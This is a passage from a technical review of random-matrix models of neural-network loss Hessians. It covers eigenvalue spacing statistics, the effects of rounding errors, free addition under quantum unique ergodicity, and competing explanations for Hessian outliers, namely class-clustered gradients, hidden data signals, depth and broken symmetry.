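The theorem behind the claim also holds with outliers. Auffinger and colleagues show that above −E∞, the probability that any critical point has a fixed number k of negative eigenvalues is at most exp(−CΛ²), where Λ is the number of variables. Such a point can exist only if a stretch of the semicircle that normally holds a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues is nearly empty. With r outliers, interlacing means that the GOE part must have at most k + r negative eigenvalues, which is just as improbable. The average number of critical points and the effect of bounded spikes on the determinant in the Kac–Rice formula both grow only exponentially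 in Λ, too slowly to offset a factor of exp(−CΛ²).

Granziol also overlooks the direction of the estimate. The estimate bounds the chance that the k-th smallest eigenvalue is too high, and negative outliers only make the smallest eigenvalues lower.

The layers are more fragile because a single eigenvalue separates each one from the next, and one eigenvalue is far more likely to move than a stretch of the bulk is to empty. *Complexity of Gaussian random fields with isotropic increments* (2022) uses the estimate that the probability of the k-th smallest GOE eigenvalue leaving the bulk falls only exponentially with the matrix size. The layer boundaries −E₀, −E₁, −E₂, … depend on the exact rate.

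In the original theorem, critical points below −Eₖ have fewer than k negative eigenvalues. This bound still holds if all the outliers are positive, because positive outliers cannot raise that number. With r bounded outliers of either sign, the same interlacing argument raises the bound to k + r. But one negative spike can remove the layer that contains only minima. In the 3-spin glass, at an energy of −1.655, a spike of −4 in the Hessian puts an eigenvalue at about −0.5 and turns a minimum into a saddle.

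Such a spike could not occur at every critical point, because every smooth function on a sphere has a minimum. Adding outliers to the Hessian alone does not define a landscape, so to recalculate the layers we would need a random function that produces the outliers, and the joint distribution of its energy, gradient and Hessian.

| Estimate | What the proof needs | Effect of r bounded outliers |
|---|---|---|
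| Fraction of negative eigenvalues at a given energy | the limiting density | changes by at most r/Λ |
| No critical points with a fixed number of negative eigenvalues above −E∞ | the density, with an error of exp(−CΛ²) | survives |
| Fewer than k negative eigenvalues below −Eₖ | the law of the extreme eigenvalues | k becomes k + r; no change if all outliers are positive |
| Exact layer boundaries and numbers of minima | the exact GOE rate for the extreme eigenvalues | needs a new calculation |

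*A Universal Lower Bound for the Complexity of Gaussian-Divisible Spin Glasses* (Kivimae and McKenna, 2026) studies spin glasses whose couplings are the sum of a normal variable and an independent variable that need not be normal. Kivimae and McKenna prove that if the tails of the second variable decay exponentially or faster, the average number of critical points in any open range of energies grows at least as fast as in the normal case. For p = 3, the average number across all energies is at least about 2^(Λ/2).

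The probabilities of unusual extreme eigenvalues are less robust. Kivimae and McKenna cite results for Wigner matrices in which the rate matches the GOE rate for one class of light-tailed entries but generally differs for other light-tailed entries. They also cite results for heavy-tailed entries, where even the rate's dependence on matrix size changes. However, the depth of the global minimum still tends to −E₀ whenever the couplings have finite moments, so E₀ does not require the exact GOE law, even though the original calculation used it.

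The shape of the bulk counts more strongly against the layered structure than the outliers do. Interlacing puts a useful limit on how much a rank-r perturbation can change the bulk only when r is small. In the residual network that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, which has 460,000 weights, a perturbation would need a rank of several hundred thousand to turn a semicircle into the observed peak at zero.

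## Which random-matrix predictions hold in real networks?

The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws, which describe the overall density of eigenvalues, fail for measured Hessians. Random-matrix theory also predicts the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues, and this prediction depends much less on how the entries are distributed. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, found that the spacings in several small networks match those of the GOE. Rounding errors may have produced some of this evidence, and even a perfect match would not determine the index, the shape of the bulk or the number of outliers.

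### Spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues

Local statistics describe the spacing between nearby eigenvalues, which a coarse histogram doesn't show. For example, a hundred eigenvalues between 0 and 1 would give much the same histogram whether they were evenly spaced or scattered independently. To compare dense and sparse parts of a spectrum, physicists first unfold it by replacing each eigenvalue λ with P·F(λ), where P is the number of eigenvalues and F(λ) is the expected fraction below λ. This makes the average spacing 1 everywhere.

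For the GOE, the density of an unfolded spacing s is very close to a formula called the Wigner surmise:

ρ(s) = (π/2)·s·exp(−πs²/4).

The Wigner surmise is exact for a 2 × 2 matrix. If the diagonal entries are a and c and the off-diagonal entry is b, the gap between the eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). In the GOE, a − c and 2b are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, so the gap is the distance from the origin to a random point in the plane. A small gap requires both variables to be near zero, which is unlikely, and this scarcity of small gaps is called level repulsion. Independent eigenvalues show no repulsion, and their spacings follow the Poisson law, ρ(s) = exp(−s).

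Unfolding requires a good estimate of F. Atas, Bogomolny and colleagues (2012), in *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings*, studied a statistic that avoids it, the ratio r of one spacing to the one before. The local density cancels, provided it barely changes across three neighbouring eigenvalues. From 3 × 3 GOE matrices they derived the density

ρ(r) = 27(r + r²) / [8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)],

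which stays within about 5% of simulations of large matrices. For independent eigenvalues it is 1/(1 + r)².

| | GOE | Independent eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Spacings below a tenth of the mean | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Spacings above three times the mean | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| Ratios r above 10 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Average of the smaller of r and 1/r | 0.531 | 0.386 |

The spacings of nuclear energy levels match the Wigner surmise even though the density of levels is not a semicircle. In the joint density of GOE eigenvalues, the factors |λᵢ − λⱼ| produce the repulsion. A separate factor confines the eigenvalues to a finite range and makes their density semicircular. Weidenmüller and Mitchell explain that a different confining factor can produce any given density. But the confining factor hardly changes over a few neighbouring eigenvalues, so the spacing statistics stay the same. *Average weighted ratio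 of consecutive level spacings for infinite-dimensional orthogonal random matrices* (2025) also notes that spacings away from the edge of the spectrum obey the same statistics under very mild conditions on the density.

*Random Matrices* reports that 1,726 nuclear spacings from 32 nuclei match the GOE, and that the density of nuclear levels grows almost exponentially with energy. *From Regular to Chaotic States in Atomic Nuclei* reports that spacings at low excitation energies instead follow the Poisson law or lie between Poisson and the GOE.

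Very weak coupling is enough to produce GOE spacings. Weidenmüller and Mitchell point out that eigenvalues mix strongly once a typical off-diagonal entry is as large as the mean spacing. For example, a diagonal matrix with 10,000 independent entries spread evenly between −2 and 2 has a mean spacing of 0.0004. Adding a GOE matrix with entries of about 0.002 should bring the spacings close to the Wigner surmise, but the average squared eigenvalue rises only from 1.33 to 1.37 and the eigenvalue density stays nearly flat.

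### Exact Hessians of small networks

Lanczos estimates like those of Granziol and Juarev cannot measure spacings, because they give a density rather than individual eigenvalues. The 2021 experiments calculated every eigenvalue exactly, but the computation this takes grows as the cube of the number of weights. A network with ten million weights would need about a hundred million times as much computation as the largest MNIST network in those experiments.

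Baskerville and colleagues used MNIST to study softmax regression (a classifier with a single layer of weights) and networks with two and three hidden layers. The Hessians of these models had between 7,850 and 20,060 rows. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network to 69% accuracy, and a single layer on features from a pretrained ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network. To test a problem without images or classes, they trained a network with squared loss to predict bicycle rentals from 13 inputs in the Bike data set.

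They computed Hessians on batches of 64 examples and, for some of the models, over whole data sets. To unfold the batch spectra, they estimated F from a random two thirds of the batches and measured spacings in the remaining third. For whole data sets, which give only one spectrum each, they used ratios.

The histograms of spacings and ratios agreed closely with the GOE, although none of the densities was a semicircle. For softmax regression and fully connected networks, Baskerville and colleagues saw no difference between training and test data, between batches and whole data sets, or between trained and untrained models. The ratios for the convolutional network, and for the Bike network and its Gauss–Newton term H0, also matched the GOE.

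They judged the agreement from histograms and did not report the average ratio. The average would have made the comparison sharper, because 10,000 ratios determine it to within about 0.003, while the GOE and Poisson values differ by 0.145. The plots also left out ratios above 10, where the Poisson law has six times as much probability as the GOE.

Spacings and ratios test only the shortest distances along the spectrum. The GOE also predicts that eigenvalues are very evenly spread over longer stretches. In a stretch expected to contain 100 eigenvalues, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the GOE, compared with 10 for independent eigenvalues. Nuclear physicists tested a related long-range statistic, but the 2021 experiments did not.

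### Eigenvalues at zero and rounding errors

Many of these Hessians have eigenvalues of exactly zero, and the unfolded spacings fit the surmise only after Baskerville and colleagues removed eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude. In the MNIST network with three hidden layers, this removed 29% to 40% of the eigenvalues, depending on the batch.

The cut-off of 10⁻²⁰ is too low to remove every zero eigenvalue. Rounding typically turns a zero eigenvalue into a small number, about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue in double precision and 10⁻⁷ times in single precision, and both are usually far above the cut-off. Rounding errors form something like a random symmetric matrix, so its eigenvalues could follow the surmise for reasons unrelated to the network.

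The batch size limits how many Hessian eigenvalues can be nonzero. In softmax regression with ten classes, each example adds a matrix of rank at most 9 to the Hessian, so 64 examples give at most 576 nonzero eigenvalues. In the three-layer network, each of the ten first-layer units has 785 weights, including a bias, but the loss on a batch of 64 images depends on at most 64 linear combinations of them. At least 721 eigenvalues per unit are therefore zero, or 7,210 in total.

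| Matrix, on a batch of 64 | Eigenvalues | Nonzero at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian, softmax regression on MNIST | 7,850 | 576 |
| Hessian, one layer on ResNet-34 features | about 5,130 | 576 |
| Hessian, three hidden layers on MNIST | 20,060 | 12,850 |
| H0, Bike network | about 16,600 | 64 |

At least 36% of the three-layer network's eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero. In the batches where the cut-off removed only 29%, at least about a tenth of the remaining eigenvalues must be rounding errors. The problem is worse for the ResNet-34 features, where at least 89% of the eigenvalues should be exactly zero. Baskerville and colleagues report that the spacings for these features match the surmise without any cut-off. Most of that histogram must come from rounding errors, which suggests that rounding errors alone can produce GOE spacings.

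Two other results are less vulnerable to this problem. In *Machine Learning and Random Matrices*, Keating (2024) shows spacings for untrained softmax regression on MNIST with cut-offs as high as 10⁻⁴, which should remove most rounding errors. Keating describes the match with the GOE as close, but the largest spacings do not fit. The histogram extends to about 40 times the mean spacing with no cut-off and about 6 times with a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, while the surmise gives a spacing above 6 times the mean a probability of less than 10⁻¹². A poor estimate of F where the spectrum is sparse could explain this.

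The ratios over whole MNIST data sets are also better evidence, because with thousands of images the number of examples limits the rank less severely. For softmax regression, at least a tenth of the eigenvalues are still zero, since adding the same vector to the weights of all ten classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax regression is also a poor stand-in for a deep network because its outputs are linear in the weights, so the residual term H1 is zero and the loss has no saddles. Repeating the tests on the multilayer networks with a cut-off well above rounding error would resolve much of the uncertainty.

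### Free addition without rotation invariance

The 2021 results motivated a more general model of the Hessian in the 2022 paper by Baskerville and colleagues. They write the Hessian on a batch of B examples as

H_B = A + s(B)·X,

where A is the Hessian of the expected loss, X is random noise and s(B) shrinks as the batch grows. A has a few outliers, and most of its other eigenvalues are zero. The noise can have almost any smooth limiting density, so the model does not need a semicircle, and the paper allows for a sharp peak at zero.

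This model replaces rotation invariance with quantum unique ergodicity, a condition under which the eigenvectors of X have no preferred directions. For any fixed unit vector q and a few unit eigenvectors u of X, the values of P(qᵀu)² must have nearly the same joint moments as the squares of independent standard normal variables, so each squared overlap (qᵀu)² is about 1/P on average. Rotation invariance is stronger, because it fixes the joint distribution of all P eigenvectors at once.

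In the earlier example, free addition failed because X had random entries only in its top-left quarter. Quantum unique ergodicity excludes this X, because every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue has zero overlap with half of the coordinate directions.

Baskerville and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for free addition if the spectral density of X also converges quickly to its limit. For an independent symmetric matrix D with a limiting density, the density of X + D then tends to the free sum. The proof replaces X with a randomly rotated copy that has the same eigenvalues, as Pennington and Bahri did in their rotation test, and shows that the average Stieltjes transform hardly changes. The change is small because the integral for that transform involves X only through the trace of its product with a matrix of small, fixed rank, so only a few overlaps matter, and quantum unique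 ergodicity controls them.

Simulations tested the theorem on sums of 500 × 500 Wigner and Wishart matrices with non-normal entries, and on sums involving the adjacency matrices of random graphs. The eigenvalue histograms matched the free sums. This supports the theorem, but it is less clear that the noise in a network satisfies the theorem's conditions.

The argument that quantum unique ergodicity holds in real networks starts from the observed eigenvalue spacings. Mathematicians usually prove GOE spacings using a local law, which states that, for a random matrix X, the matrix (zI − X)⁻¹ stays close to a fixed matrix even when z is only slightly farther from the real axis than the mean spacing. If that fixed matrix is a multiple of the identity, the local law is called isotropic, and Baskerville and colleagues argue that quantum unique ergodicity should follow. They consider an anisotropic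 law, which has a different fixed matrix, more plausible for networks because Hessian entries depend on one another, but they know of no result that derives quantum unique ergodicity from such a law. GOE spacings also do not imply a local law of either kind.

The condition can fail on MNIST, for example. Some corner pixels are black in every image, so raising the weight of one and lowering the weight of another by the same amount never changes the output. Every eigenvector of X with a nonzero eigenvalue is orthogonal to that direction, so the squared overlap is zero instead of the roughly 1/P that quantum unique ergodicity requires. We could delete such weights, but the noise may still be much larger in some layers than in others.

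### How outliers change with batch size

The model predicts how an outlier θ of A moves when noise is added. Keeping only the mean and variance of the noise gives

λ(B) ≈ θ + m/B^υ + (k/B^(2υ))·(1/θ + c/θ²),

where m and k are the mean and variance of the noise density, c measures how far the rest of A is from zero, and s(B) = B^(−υ). If υ = ½ and m and c are zero, the shift is k/(Bθ), as in the semicircle formula for small batches.

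Baskerville and colleagues fitted this formula to the five largest eigenvalues of their three networks, averaging each eigenvalue over ten random batches of each size. For each network and stage of training, the five eigenvalues share m, k, c and υ, but each has its own θ. They tried values of υ from 0.1 to 0.9, searched for the five values of θ by gradient descent, and obtained the other constants by linear regression. This produced 34 fits and 170 curves.

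A poor fit, like those for VGG-16 and the fully connected network after training, doesn't show which assumption failed. The noise may change in more than scale as the batch grows, the matrix A may have too many eigenvalues away from zero, or quantum unique ergodicity may not hold.

The fitted constants also raise doubts about the model. The mean m was close to zero before training and generally grew during training. But if A is the average of the batch Hessians, the noise averages to zero in every entry, so the noise's mean eigenvalue should be zero too. Batch normalization complicates this argument for the residual network by making one example's loss depend on the others in the batch, but this VGG-16 did not use it. A nonzero m may be compensating for an effect that the model leaves out. The finding that the best υ is generally not ½ is uncertain, because Baskerville and colleagues write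 later in the same paper that ½ gives roughly the best fit. The constant c stayed small, which is consistent with the assumption that most of A's eigenvalues are near zero.

Even a good fit is only limited evidence for quantum unique ergodicity, because ordinary perturbation theory can give a shift of the same form as the random-matrix formula. When A's other eigenvalues are near zero, the average shift it gives is about |Ev|²/θ, where E is the noise on a batch and v is the eigenvector of an outlier θ. Quantum unique ergodicity adds the prediction that |Ev|² is the same for all five outliers, which is why they can share one value of k. This prediction may not hold in a trained network, since the examples that make a direction steep may also make its curvature vary most between batches. Fitting a separate k to each outlier would test it directly.

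### What matching spacings can support

GOE spacings do not determine the index or the shape of the bulk. Adding 3 to every eigenvalue of a GOE matrix whose semicircle runs from −2 to 2 changes the index from ½ to 0 but leaves every spacing unchanged. Cubing every eigenvalue creates a sharp peak at zero but does not change the unfolded spacings, because unfolding depends only on the order of the eigenvalues. Outliers are also hard to detect from spacings. Ten outliers in a Hessian with 20,060 eigenvalues affect about ten spacings, too few to notice in a histogram.

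In a similar demonstration in the 2021 paper, Baskerville and colleagues simulated Hessians of random Gaussian functions with several different eigenvalue densities, including some with many zero eigenvalues and others with 20 outliers. The histograms of spacing ratios were indistinguishable.

GOE spacings are evidence that directions in weight space are coupled. If the Hessian split into many independent blocks, the combined spacings would approach the Poisson law. Pennington and Bahri's refined model of H1 has one block per hidden unit, so H1 alone would have nearly Poisson spacings in a wide network. Exact symmetries can also break the Wigner surmise, because Arjevani shows that they produce repeated eigenvalues, which have zero spacing.

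Baskerville and colleagues suggest the stronger conclusion that GOE spacings indicate training cannot be reduced to a smaller set of equations. They draw an analogy with quantum physics, where chaotic systems have GOE spacings and simpler, exactly solvable systems have Poisson spacings. The analogy is weak, because untrained networks have the same spacings as trained ones. Matching spacings also don't show that anything is random. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function are fixed numbers, yet they seem to have the same spacing statistics as the GOE's complex counterpart (Baron 2026, *Random matrix theory*).

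Some random-matrix tools may work without a classical density. For example, the Kac–Rice formula for the expected number of critical points uses the average absolute determinant of the Hessian. For many kinds of random matrix, the logarithm of this average, divided by P, tends to the average of log|λ| over the limiting density. The 2022 paper assumes the same for networks and argues that the peak at zero makes the average of log|λ| negative, which would reduce the number of critical points. But multiplying the loss by a large enough constant makes that average positive without changing the number of critical points. Estimating this number therefore also requires the probability density of the gradient, which the paper does not calculate for a real network.

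A local law would also help explain damping, the small constant δ that some optimizers add to a curvature estimate before dividing the gradient by it. If δ is much larger than the learning rate times the length of the gradient divided by P, the inverse of the damped estimate acts almost like a fixed matrix, so the noise in each training step comes only from the gradient. Baskerville and colleagues derive this from an assumed local law but do not test it in a network.

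Spacings are more informative when a theory also predicts their average size. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) does this for weight matrices instead of Hessians. When training drives two eigenvalues towards the same value, noise from random batches keeps them apart. The paper derives that their spacing follows the Wigner surmise, with a mean proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In the Hessian experiments, unfolding removes the mean spacing before the comparison.

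## Where do the outliers come from?

A spiked model reproduces a Hessian's outliers once a theorist has chosen the spikes, but it does not explain why the outliers arise. Theorists have traced them to gradients that cluster by class, a signal hidden in the data, the network's depth, and an approximate symmetry of the network. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different outliers.

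### Gradients that cluster by class

A classifier with k classes has k outputs, which the softmax function turns into a vector of probabilities p. For each training example, the gradient of each output with respect to the weights is a column of J. With cross-entropy loss, H0 combines these columns using each example's matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured the angles between these gradients before and after training, in fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU and tanh units. Gradients of the same output pointed in similar directions for different examples, slightly more so when the examples belonged to that output's class. Gradients of different outputs were nearly orthogonal.

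We can therefore write each gradient of output a as a mean gradient cₐ plus a residual that depends on the example. If the residuals are independent of the probabilities, the cross terms average out, and

H0 ≈ Σₐ Σ_b Pₐ_b cₐc_bᵀ + noise.

P is the average of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the examples. The double sum acts as the spike, and the noise comes from the residuals. The spike has rank at most k − 1 because each example's probabilities sum to 1, which makes every row of P sum to zero.

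Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and the network gives every example's correct class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine 0.011. All the diagonal entries of P are then equal, and so are all the off-diagonal ones. P has one eigenvalue of zero, and the other nine are all

(1 − (0.9 − 0.011)²)/10 ≈ 0.021.

If the ten mean gradients are orthogonal and have length g, H0 has nine outliers at about 0.021g². Fort and Ganguli's simulations used 300 examples, 1,000 weights, mean gradients of length 1 and residuals of length 0.7. With these sizes, the noise eigenvalues in this example stay below 0.001, so the nine outliers, at about 0.021, are far outside the bulk.

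The same formula describes how the outliers change during training. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has outliers at 0.1g², and at a confidence of 0.99 they fall to 0.0022g². But Fort and Ganguli found that the gradients grow longer during training, so in their model the top eigenvalue rises while the growth of g dominates and falls once the network is confident. Earlier experiments on convolutional networks had found the same rise and fall. The model also reproduces the finding that the loss gradient lies mostly in the directions of the outliers. In one simulation, the top ten of 1,000 eigenvectors accounted for 71% of the gradient's squared length.

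Fort and Ganguli's model gives k − 1 outliers, but they report k outliers when the mean gradients have unequal lengths. The extra outlier cannot come from the double sum, which has rank k − 1 whatever the lengths, so it would have to come from the noise or from the cross terms that the approximation drops.

The model takes the clustering from measurements and does not explain it. Part of the clustering comes from the last layer, where each output has its own weights, so the last-layer parts of two outputs' gradients are exactly orthogonal. For a single output, the last-layer part of the gradient is the vector of hidden activations. Rectified activations are never negative, so even for two unrelated examples the cosine between these vectors is about 1/π, or 0.32, when the units receive independent standard normal inputs. Tanh activations can have either sign, so the clustering in tanh networks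 must have another cause, such as features that most images share.

The word "class" is a little misleading, because the number of outliers depends on the number of outputs. The labels do not appear in H0 when the loss is cross-entropy, and in the random model they affect only the loss gradient. The data play a larger role in Papyan's 2019 account, because it groups the gradients by each example's true class. As Arjevani points out, Papyan estimated the parts of this decomposition from data, while Fort and Ganguli assumed that the residuals are random.

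Unequal class frequencies would spread the outliers out. If a network has learned only how common each class is, then P = diag(f) − ffᵀ, where f is the vector of class frequencies, and the eigenvalues of P are roughly as unequal as the frequencies. The outliers of rare classes could then fall within the bulk. This matters for language models, whose classes are tokens with very different frequencies.

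Fort and Ganguli drop the residual term H1, which limits the model to the positive outliers of H0. Regression is a harder problem for this explanation. A network with one output has one mean gradient, which can produce at most one outlier, but Arjevani finds that the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs.

### A signal in the data

Outliers can also mark directions in the data that a network has yet to learn. Theorists study this in teacher–student models, where a network (the student) trains on labels produced by a known rule (the teacher). *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses a teacher that depends on only a few hidden directions of the input. The inputs are independent standard normal vectors. The student has one hidden layer, and training changes only its first-layer weights.

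For such a network, the part of the Hessian that belongs to one hidden unit has the form

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is an input, n is the number of examples, and gᵢ depends on the label and on the network's current output. In a wide network, the lowest eigenvalues come almost entirely from H1, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss times the curvature of the activation function.

A simplified case shows where an outlier comes from. Let z be the component of an input along one hidden direction, and let the label be z². Let g be −1 for the 32% of examples whose label exceeds 1, and +1 for the rest. With unlimited data, the curvature in any direction orthogonal to the hidden one is the average of g, which is 0.37. Along the hidden direction, the curvature is the average of gz², which is −0.60 because g is negative for the examples with the largest z². The hidden direction is therefore an eigenvector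 with a negative eigenvalue, separate from all the others.

Finite data spread the other eigenvalues into a bulk. Let δ be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. Montanari and Wang's equations for the outlier and the edge of the bulk give these values for the simplified case:

| Examples per input, δ | Lower edge of the bulk | Outlier | Squared overlap with the hidden direction |
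|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.51 | none | 0 |
| 2 | −1.17 | −1.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | −0.66 | −0.90 | 0.68 |
| 16 | −0.13 | −0.67 | 0.93 |

The outlier appears when δ passes about 1. This is a BBP transition, but it happens because more data narrow the bulk, whereas in the usual version the spike grows. Below the threshold, the Hessian still has many negative eigenvalues, but none of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues point towards the hidden direction.

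In an actual network, gᵢ depends on weights that training has fitted to the same examples. Earlier analyses avoided this difficulty by evaluating the Hessian at weights chosen independently of the data, or on fresh examples. Montanari and Wang prove that the threshold exists when training reuses its examples, and give equations for calculating it. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent after any fixed number of steps, including zero, as the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion. A second theorem describes the limit of many steps, provided the equations for the training dynamics converge.

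The theorems concern hidden directions that gradient descent cannot find in a fixed number of steps. For example, if the label is z², it is the same for z and −z, so no average of the inputs weighted by a function of the label points along the hidden direction. If the label depends on two components and stays the same when they are swapped, gradient descent can generally find their sum quickly but not their difference. Montanari and Wang argue that the network first learns the easy directions and then reaches a region where the gradient is small. There, the negative outliers let it escape along the hard directions.

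The proofs establish the outliers but not this escape, which should take a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The theorems don't cover that many steps, but simulations support the argument. For a single unit learning z², training from random weights began to succeed close to the predicted threshold of about 6.0 examples per input. The best known spectral method, which computes an eigenvector of a specially weighted data matrix, needs only 0.5. The network needs more because its loss and activation function determine the values gᵢ, and these are far from the best choice.

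The threshold may also explain some cases of grokking, in which a network first overfits its training data and only much later does well on new data. In a simulation with 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the unit aligned with the hidden direction, and the gap between the losses closed.

This explanation does not account for the outliers that Sagun, Papyan and others measured after training, which are positive and come mainly from H0. The outliers in Montanari and Wang's theorems are negative, and in wide networks they come from H1. They more closely resemble the large negative eigenvalues that Ghorbani and colleagues saw disappear within 400 steps of training, though that observation does not show what those directions represented. The theorems also require smooth activation functions, which excludes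 rectified units, and assume that the inputs have no structure, while the pixels of real images are strongly correlated.

### Depth

Unequal variance in the data is an obvious source of unequal curvature. If one input direction has a hundred times the variance of another, the Hessian eigenvalues associated with its weights will tend to be much larger. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a gap in the eigenvalues can appear without this imbalance. They studied deep linear networks whose inputs have equal variance in every direction and whose target map treats all the directions it uses equally.

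The two-weight network from earlier already shows the effect. At its minimum, where both weights are 1, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2. In a chain of L weights, each equal to 1, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the input x. If x has variance 1, H0 is an L × L matrix of ones, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is L.

If we add a second input, also of variance 1, that does not affect the target, it enters through its own first-layer weight, which is zero at the minimum. Only this weight can change the network's response to the second input, so the weight adds an eigenvalue of 1. All L layers can change the response to the first input, and their contributions to the curvature add up. The two nonzero eigenvalues are therefore L and 1, even though the inputs have the same variance.

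Deng and colleagues prove a general version for networks with L layers, d inputs and K outputs whose target map has rank r. The Hessian has r² large eigenvalues and r(d + K − 2r) smaller ones, and the rest are zero. The large eigenvalues are L times the size of the smaller ones. They simulated a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and a target of rank 4. Of its 920 Hessian eigenvalues, 16 were large and 72 were smaller, and the large ones were about 3 times the size of the smaller ones.

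The theorem assumes that all the layers start with matching singular values and that the singular vectors of their product already agree with those of the target. Gradient descent then changes only the singular values. As the loss approaches zero, H1 disappears and H0 has the two groups. When Deng and colleagues added a tanh function after every layer, the ratio still followed L for depths from 2 to 7. This simulation relaxed the assumption of linearity but kept the other settings, including the aligned start.

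To see how much the data matter, we can repeat the calculation without assuming that they are balanced. Suppose the target has singular values sᵢ, the input variance along its j-th input direction is vⱼ, and the layers share the singular values equally, so that each has aᵢ = sᵢ^(1/L). At an exact fit, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are then

λᵢⱼ = vⱼ · (aᵢ^(2L−2) + aᵢ^(2L−4)aⱼ² + … + aⱼ^(2L−2)),

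with one term for each layer. If aᵢ or aⱼ is zero, only one term remains.

With three layers, equal input variances of 1, and a target with singular values 8 and 1, the group of eigenvalues that should be larger consists of 48, 21, 21 and 3, while the other group consists of copies of 16 and 1. The eigenvalue of 3 lies below the copies of 16, so there is no longer a clean gap between the groups. Input variances can also remove the gap. In the chain with two inputs, giving the ignored input a variance of L makes the two eigenvalues equal.

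Depth alone is therefore enough to separate eigenvalues in this model, but it multiplies the curvature by at most L, while the effect of the data has no limit. A factor of L is small compared with the six orders of magnitude that the eigenvalues of H0 span in a language model. The paper's title overstates the case, though Deng and colleagues accept in the text that unbalanced data also produce a gap.

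The predicted number of outliers also matches measurements poorly. A linear classifier with ten classes and a target of rank 10 would have 100 eigenvalues in the larger group, while trained image classifiers have about ten outliers.

### Broken symmetry

Arjevani's explanation starts from a fact about symmetric matrices. If a k × k matrix is unchanged by every reordering of its coordinates, its diagonal entries all equal some number a, and its off-diagonal entries all equal some number b. The matrix then has one eigenvalue a + (k − 1)b and k − 1 eigenvalues equal to a − b. A small change to the matrix breaks the symmetry and splits the repeated eigenvalue into k − 1 nearby ones, which look like a cluster or a set of outliers on a plot of the spectrum.

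Arjevani argues that the Hessians of trained networks are versions of such symmetric matrices with the symmetry broken. One finds the symmetric version, which Arjevani calls the reference, by changing the problem slightly, for instance by removing a bias or moving the centres of the classes. The symmetry of the reference forces many eigenvalues to be zero and others to repeat. The repeated eigenvalues split when one returns to the original problem.

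The usual way to find the symmetry is to look for changes of the weights, such as swapping two hidden units, that leave both the loss and the trained weights unchanged. In Arjevani's examples, this typically fails because the trained weights have no such symmetry, even though their Hessian does. The extra symmetry comes from combining the network's derivatives with the data.

The simplest example has two classes of points in the plane, normally distributed around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. At certain optimal weights, a small change to the first layer has the same effect if we swap the coordinates of both the input and the change. Since the Hessian averages over the data, it is then unchanged if we swap the coordinates of the change alone. The Hessian has this symmetry even when swapping and rescaling hidden units would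 alter the weights.

This network has two units in each hidden layer and 18 weights, counting all its biases. Twelve of its Hessian's eigenvalues are zero. In the reference, which lacks the final layer's biases, the six nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs of equal values. Restoring those biases splits two of the pairs, and the larger of the two split pairs becomes the two outliers that Sagun and colleagues observed in 2016. Interlacing inequalities limit how far the eigenvalues can move.

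The main example has 15 classes in 15 dimensions, with centres drawn at random from a sphere. The network has two hidden layers of 30 rectified units and no biases, which gives 1,800 weights. Arjevani writes down weights that classify the points as well as any method can. The reference instead uses the nearest set of 15 perpendicular centres, so that exchanging any two classes amounts to rotating the data.

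At the reference, 960 eigenvalues are exactly zero. Only 29 stay away from zero as the number of classes, k, grows, and the other 811 shrink at least as fast as 1/k. One of the large eigenvalues has multiplicity 14. When the centres return to their random positions, it splits into 14 separate outliers, one fewer than the number of classes.

This example's weak point is its claim that the reference is close to the original. Random centres in as many dimensions as there are classes are far from perpendicular. The matrix that lists them has singular values from near 0 to near 2, while those of the perpendicular set are all 1. So the difference between the two matrices is about as large as the perpendicular matrix itself, and general bounds on how far eigenvalues can move give little assurance when the difference is that large. The computed spectra, in which the outliers stay close to the repeated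 eigenvalue, are better evidence.

Arjevani's examples are also hard to explain with random-matrix theory. One network has only 18 weights, so a limiting density is not a natural explanation of its spectrum, and its zero eigenvalues persist even with unlimited data.

Regression is a third difficulty. Arjevani trains a network with two hidden layers to add up the positive parts of its inputs. With ten inputs and ten units in each hidden layer, the network has 231 weights. If we measure distances between weights in a way that respects the symmetry, the Hessian at certain minima has at most 11 different eigenvalues. Zero occurs at least 120 times, and two others occur 36 and 35 times. It is not obvious why a random-matrix model would produce so many repeated eigenvalues.

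These objections are strongest against models that treat the whole Hessian as random, and weaker against a spiked model, where only the noise is random.

Some of the zero eigenvalues remain even where H1 is not negligible. In the same regression problem, if all the second-layer weights and biases are positive, the second layer's units are always on, and the last two layers together act as a linear map. Different changes to those layers can then have the same effect on the output. With ten inputs, this gives at least 90 zero eigenvalues at almost every such setting of the weights, including those that are not critical points. Replacing the rectified units with a smooth version called GELU removes these zeros.

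Outliers can come from the network's architecture. Arjevani analyses a simplified version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with one channel per convolutional layer. Its first layer slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights across a d × d image. For the same kind of regression task, in suitable coordinates, one eigenvalue grows as d⁴ and eight grow as d², while the other nonzero eigenvalues stay bounded. The nine growing eigenvalues correspond to the nine weights of the grid. Each weight affects every position in the image, so its contributions to the curvature add up, much as they do across the layers of a deep linear network.

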